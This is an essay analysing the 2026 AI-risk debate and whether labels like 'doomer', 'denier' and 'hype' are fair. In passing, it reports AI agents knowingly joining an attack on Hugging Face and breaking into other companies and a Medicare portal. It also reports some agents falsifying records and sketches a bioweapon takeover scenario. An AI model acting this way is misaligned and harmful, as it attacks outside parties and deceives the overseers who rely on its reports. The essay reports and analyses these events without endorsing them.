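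In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours. Over 90 percent of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a version of the report posted on LessWrong, quotes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. About 7 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined had also falsified parts of those records, though only in small tests.

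OpenAI and the investigators agreed that the report would not examine several questions that matter for the wider debate: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although the investigators say the report notes any important removals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the deeper inquiry METR wants, which would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs.

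Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. Cotra knows the evidence well, but her forecast isn't one of the report's findings.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting to be accused of hype.

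Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account.

Other people had said much the same when they resigned. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. Lichtenberg thinks that Coxon benefited from growing public anger about data centres, and perhaps from an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence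 of whether he is right.

### One fortnight, several vocabularies

Futrelle (2026) wrote in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation* on 14 September, that the AI industry had had a "cockroach summer". Futrelle meant that someone who sees one cockroach should suspect an infestation, and the Hugging Face attack had turned out to be one of many. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of shared code, though it called their actions at RubyGems "benign".

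The cockroach comparison is partly fair, because people did find more incidents once they looked. But Futrelle then says that Coxon "drove the same basic point home", when Coxon was making a different point. The break-ins are recorded events, while human extinction is a forecast. "AI risk deniers" could mean people who reject either, and the headline presupposes that both are beyond dispute. Roman Yampolskiy had already used the phrase in 2015 for critics of AI safety research.

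That afternoon, *The Intercept* published a very different article, Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, about Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who had all just called for a slowdown. She asks whether their calls are hype meant to attract investment, then sensibly sets their motives aside and argues that talk of extinction is "highly convenient" for them whatever they believe. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But the executives also spoke just after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, which explain the timing at least as well. Lennard also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the scare, which counts against the theory that fear attracts investors.

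Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the claims made for language models, thinks Coxon is probably a good witness to what people at the two companies believe (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus 2026). But he doubts that those people know much about how wars work or how a species might die out, since their expertise is technical. He also defends Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and against someone who called him an entry-level employee.

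In his title, Marcus nevertheless answers a stronger claim than the one Coxon made. Coxon's claim was that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030. Marcus also writes of "Doomers" with a capital letter and calls Coxon "a card-carrying member of that party", as though they were an organized group. He argues that their warnings have made the leading AI companies richer, because investors invest billions more after each one. Testing this would require separating the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which were improving over the same years.

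A few weeks later, Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Ball is right that reporters too often assume that the people who build AI must know best about its effects. But he weakens his case by calling Coxon a "junior researcher" and suggesting that Hubinger might be a mere foot soldier, when Hubinger leads a research team on this problem. His own history of the idea doesn't fit that claim either, since it includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom ran an AI company. Ball says that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the probabilities. A different framing might improve the public debate, but people would still want to know how likely extinction is.

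*Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP carried by eNCA, sorts figures in the AI debate into camps. It lists Amodei and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the doomers, and the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who want to build faster. It places OpenAI under Altman in a cautious middle, though *The Intercept* had counted Altman among the doomsayers a day earlier, on 14 September. AFP also puts Yann LeCun in the go-faster camp because he thinks the warnings are overblown, but a person can think that without wanting to go faster.

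Translators had trouble with the word "doomer" too. The English headline of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) sets up the same two camps. The German version keeps "Doomer", the French uses "alarmistes", and the Portuguese uses "céticos", or sceptics. In English, "AI sceptic" usually means a person who doubts that AI is so powerful or dangerous, so a Portuguese reader could easily mistake one side for the other.

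### "Hoax" and "regulatory capture"

American officials had used "doomer" for some time before the September scare. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that AI had not become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by that November he was using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

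Sacks made a more specific charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" in a post quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture normally means that an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it, but Sacks means that Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that would hold back its rivals. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

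The phrase combines several claims that need separate evidence. Anthropic's requests are on record, and Sacks may be right that some of them would burden small companies more than large ones. The central disagreement in the debate is whether the fear is exaggerated. The claim about motive is the weakest, and Sacks himself has been unsure of it. In March 2026 he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, but MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he also said its reasons might be ideological rather than commercial. If so, "fear-mongering" is the wrong word, because people who act on an ideology usually believe it. By August, according to Fortune (2026), he was repeating the charge of regulatory capture.

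President Donald Trump went further than Sacks. In the week of Coxon's resignation, he said that he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster", dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax and described the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that he put them in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that someone "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

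These explanations conflict. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks thinks they want regulations because their companies would gain. Alleging a conspiracy is the first of the five tactics that Diethelm and McKee listed as signs of denialism. But a bad argument against a forecast doesn't make the forecast an established fact, so Trump's talk of a hoax is not enough to make him a denialist about extinction.

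The pro-Trump newspaper headline *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Doescher, 2026) is almost a mirror image of *The Nation*'s. "Understands" works like "knows" here, so a reader who answers "No, he doesn't understand that" still seems to grant that weak AI is the real risk.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued through the autumn about both AI and civility. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate and complained that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) denied ever calling Alexander names. He stood by his view that most "doomer scenarios" are preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

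Pinker's distinction is right, but "doomer" is a poor word for preserving it because it names a kind of person, even when a writer uses it to describe a scenario. Alexander also accused Pinker of promoting personal remarks by others, who said that people who fear AI are scared because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lifestyles. Pinker disputed that this was his main contribution to the debate.

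In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) is also intemperate. He calls Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he wanted to see Pinker "squirm". His stronger argument is a list of Pinker's past doubts. In 2022, when language models failed at sums as easy as adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could do the sums, and Alexander adds that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

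This is strong evidence that Pinker underestimated how capable AI would become, but it is less relevant to whether AI will kill everyone. Pinker also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If that is true, even a very intelligent machine might need years of trials before it could carry out a plan to wipe out humanity. Alexander's reply, which is compatible with Pinker's argument, is that models keep getting better at nearly everything at once, and that nobody has given a good reason why they should stop just below the human level.

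In November, Pinker (2026) promised in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". It is unclear where that contrast leaves Hubinger, who does safety research and thinks that AI may well kill everyone. Pinker opens with an ending of the "AI 2027" scenario, which Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons and then hunts down the survivors with drones. The passage does sound preposterous, but any story with so many details is unlikely. There may be other ways for a catastrophe to happen, so ridiculing this one should lower estimates of the total risk only a little. People who predict extinction still have to describe at least one believable route to it, and Marcus complains that he has never seen them do so with any sophistication.

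Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. The higher figure comes from Alexander's post "Why I am not as much of a doomer". Both figures mean that Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive.

### Testing the charge claim by claim

The disputes over the Holocaust and HIV suggested three conditions for a fair charge of denial. The rejected proposition has to be specific and settled, the person has to be evading the evidence, and the accuser has to be able to support both points without relying on the label. The conditions give different results for three common claims about AI.

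**"AI cannot do expert work."** If this means that AI can't do any expert work, the Navier–Stokes solution refutes it. In medicine, Mounk had already pointed to studies suggesting that AI was as good as the most skilled doctors at many key tasks, including some kinds of diagnosis. If the claim means that AI can't do everything experts do, the evidence still supports it. Wijk and colleagues, for example, needed AI agents to get through the records of the Hugging Face attack but often found the agents' analysis unreliable.

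A person who now says that AI produces nothing but "slop" is contradicting a settled fact, but is a denialist only if they also evade it, for instance by deciding after each new result that the task never needed expertise. Asking for a harder test is not always evasion. A doctor may accept the studies of diagnosis and still want to see how AI performs in her own clinic, where patients forget symptoms and may have several diseases at once. Pinker's failed predictions don't make him a denialist either, because being wrong about the future is different from rejecting a result once it is in. Most of the people whom Rosenberg and Mounk described in 2025 were making forecasts or discussing how the technology works, so the label did not fit them.

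**"AI agents do not act against instructions."** The Hugging Face attack refutes a slightly more careful version of this claim, that agents never knowingly go beyond their assigned tasks in harmful ways. OpenAI itself reported the attack, outside investigators read the agents' reasoning, and other companies disclosed similar incidents. Anyone who still says that agents never do this and won't look at the records meets all three conditions.

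It is much less clear how often this happens. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6 percent used the message board and no more than 3.5 percent joined the attack. But agents that never found the board had no chance to join or refuse, and more than 90 percent of those already using it when the attack began took part. Agents in the test were also asked to hack, and some were given impossible tasks, so the rates may not apply to an agent that books flights or answers customers' emails.

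People can also accept that an incident happened and disagree about what it means. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme. Zack Korman doesn't deny the breach. He thinks the danger is real but mundane, and that the laboratories' obsession with a future "machine god" is making it worse. In the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan likewise doesn't deny that the incidents happened, but separates what they showed from what they did not.

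**"AI will probably cause extinction."** It is unfair to call someone a denialist for rejecting this claim, because it is a forecast that many experts reject. "Probably" means a chance above 50 percent. Hubinger says the chance is over 10 percent, which doesn't commit him to this claim, and Alexander's range is well below 50 percent. Estimates by people who have studied the question run from under 1 percent to 99 percent.

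The weaker claim that the risk is large enough to justify expensive precautions is also a forecast, although the break-ins may count as evidence for it. How much they count depends on how surprising they would be in a world where AI turns out to be safe. Suppose that someone starts with a P(doom) of 5 percent. If she thinks that such an attack had a 90 percent chance of happening in a world heading for catastrophe and only a 30 percent chance otherwise, she should raise her estimate to about 14 percent:

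(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14

If she thinks that badly secured software would have led to the attack in either world, she should stay at 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two people can accept the whole METR report and react as differently as Cotra and Korman did.

| Statement | Position in December 2026 | Can "denial" be fair? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't do any expert work | Refuted | Yes, if the person evades the results |
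| AI can't yet do everything experts do | Supported by the evidence | No |
| AI agents never knowingly exceed their tasks in harmful ways | Refuted | Yes, if the person evades the records |
| The break-ins were ordinary security failures | A disputed reading of known facts | No |
| AI will probably not cause extinction | A forecast | No |
| AI can't possibly cause extinction | A forecast, with more certainty than anyone has justified | No, though "overconfident" is fair |

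### "Doomer" and "hype" under the same test

The labels for people who worry about AI should meet the same standard. "Doomer" does badly on the first condition because it is seldom clear which claim the doomer is supposed to have got wrong. AFP applies the word both to Amodei, whose company builds some of the most advanced AI, and to Yudkowsky, who thinks that such systems would kill everyone. Sacks at least said that the doomer narratives were wrong, but in August 2025 a prediction about 2030 had not failed merely because it hadn't come true yet. The charge would be fair against someone who predicted a disaster by a certain date and, after that date passed, kept moving it without explanation.

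"Hype" is a better label because people can check whether a claim is exaggerated. Coxon made two claims, which need separate checks. The first is that many people who build AI believe it could kill everyone within a few years. Hubinger and other colleagues confirmed that they believed this, and even Marcus accepts that at least some companies really do. Calling this claim hype is therefore unfair unless the critic can show that the witnesses are lying. Coxon's second claim is that the belief is correct, and nobody has established whether that is exaggerated. A critic who calls it hype is also making a forecast, and ought to give a probability or at least a reason.

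The charge that everyone who warns of extinction is selling something fails more plainly. Messer (2026) makes this charge in the *Fortune* article *The death of humanity*: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Calling the warnings "selling" assumes the conclusion, and a researcher who gives up his job to issue a warning is at least a difficult case for the charge. The article's summary describes what is really arriving as "the most magical age in human history", which is also a forecast and a much less guarded one than Hubinger's.
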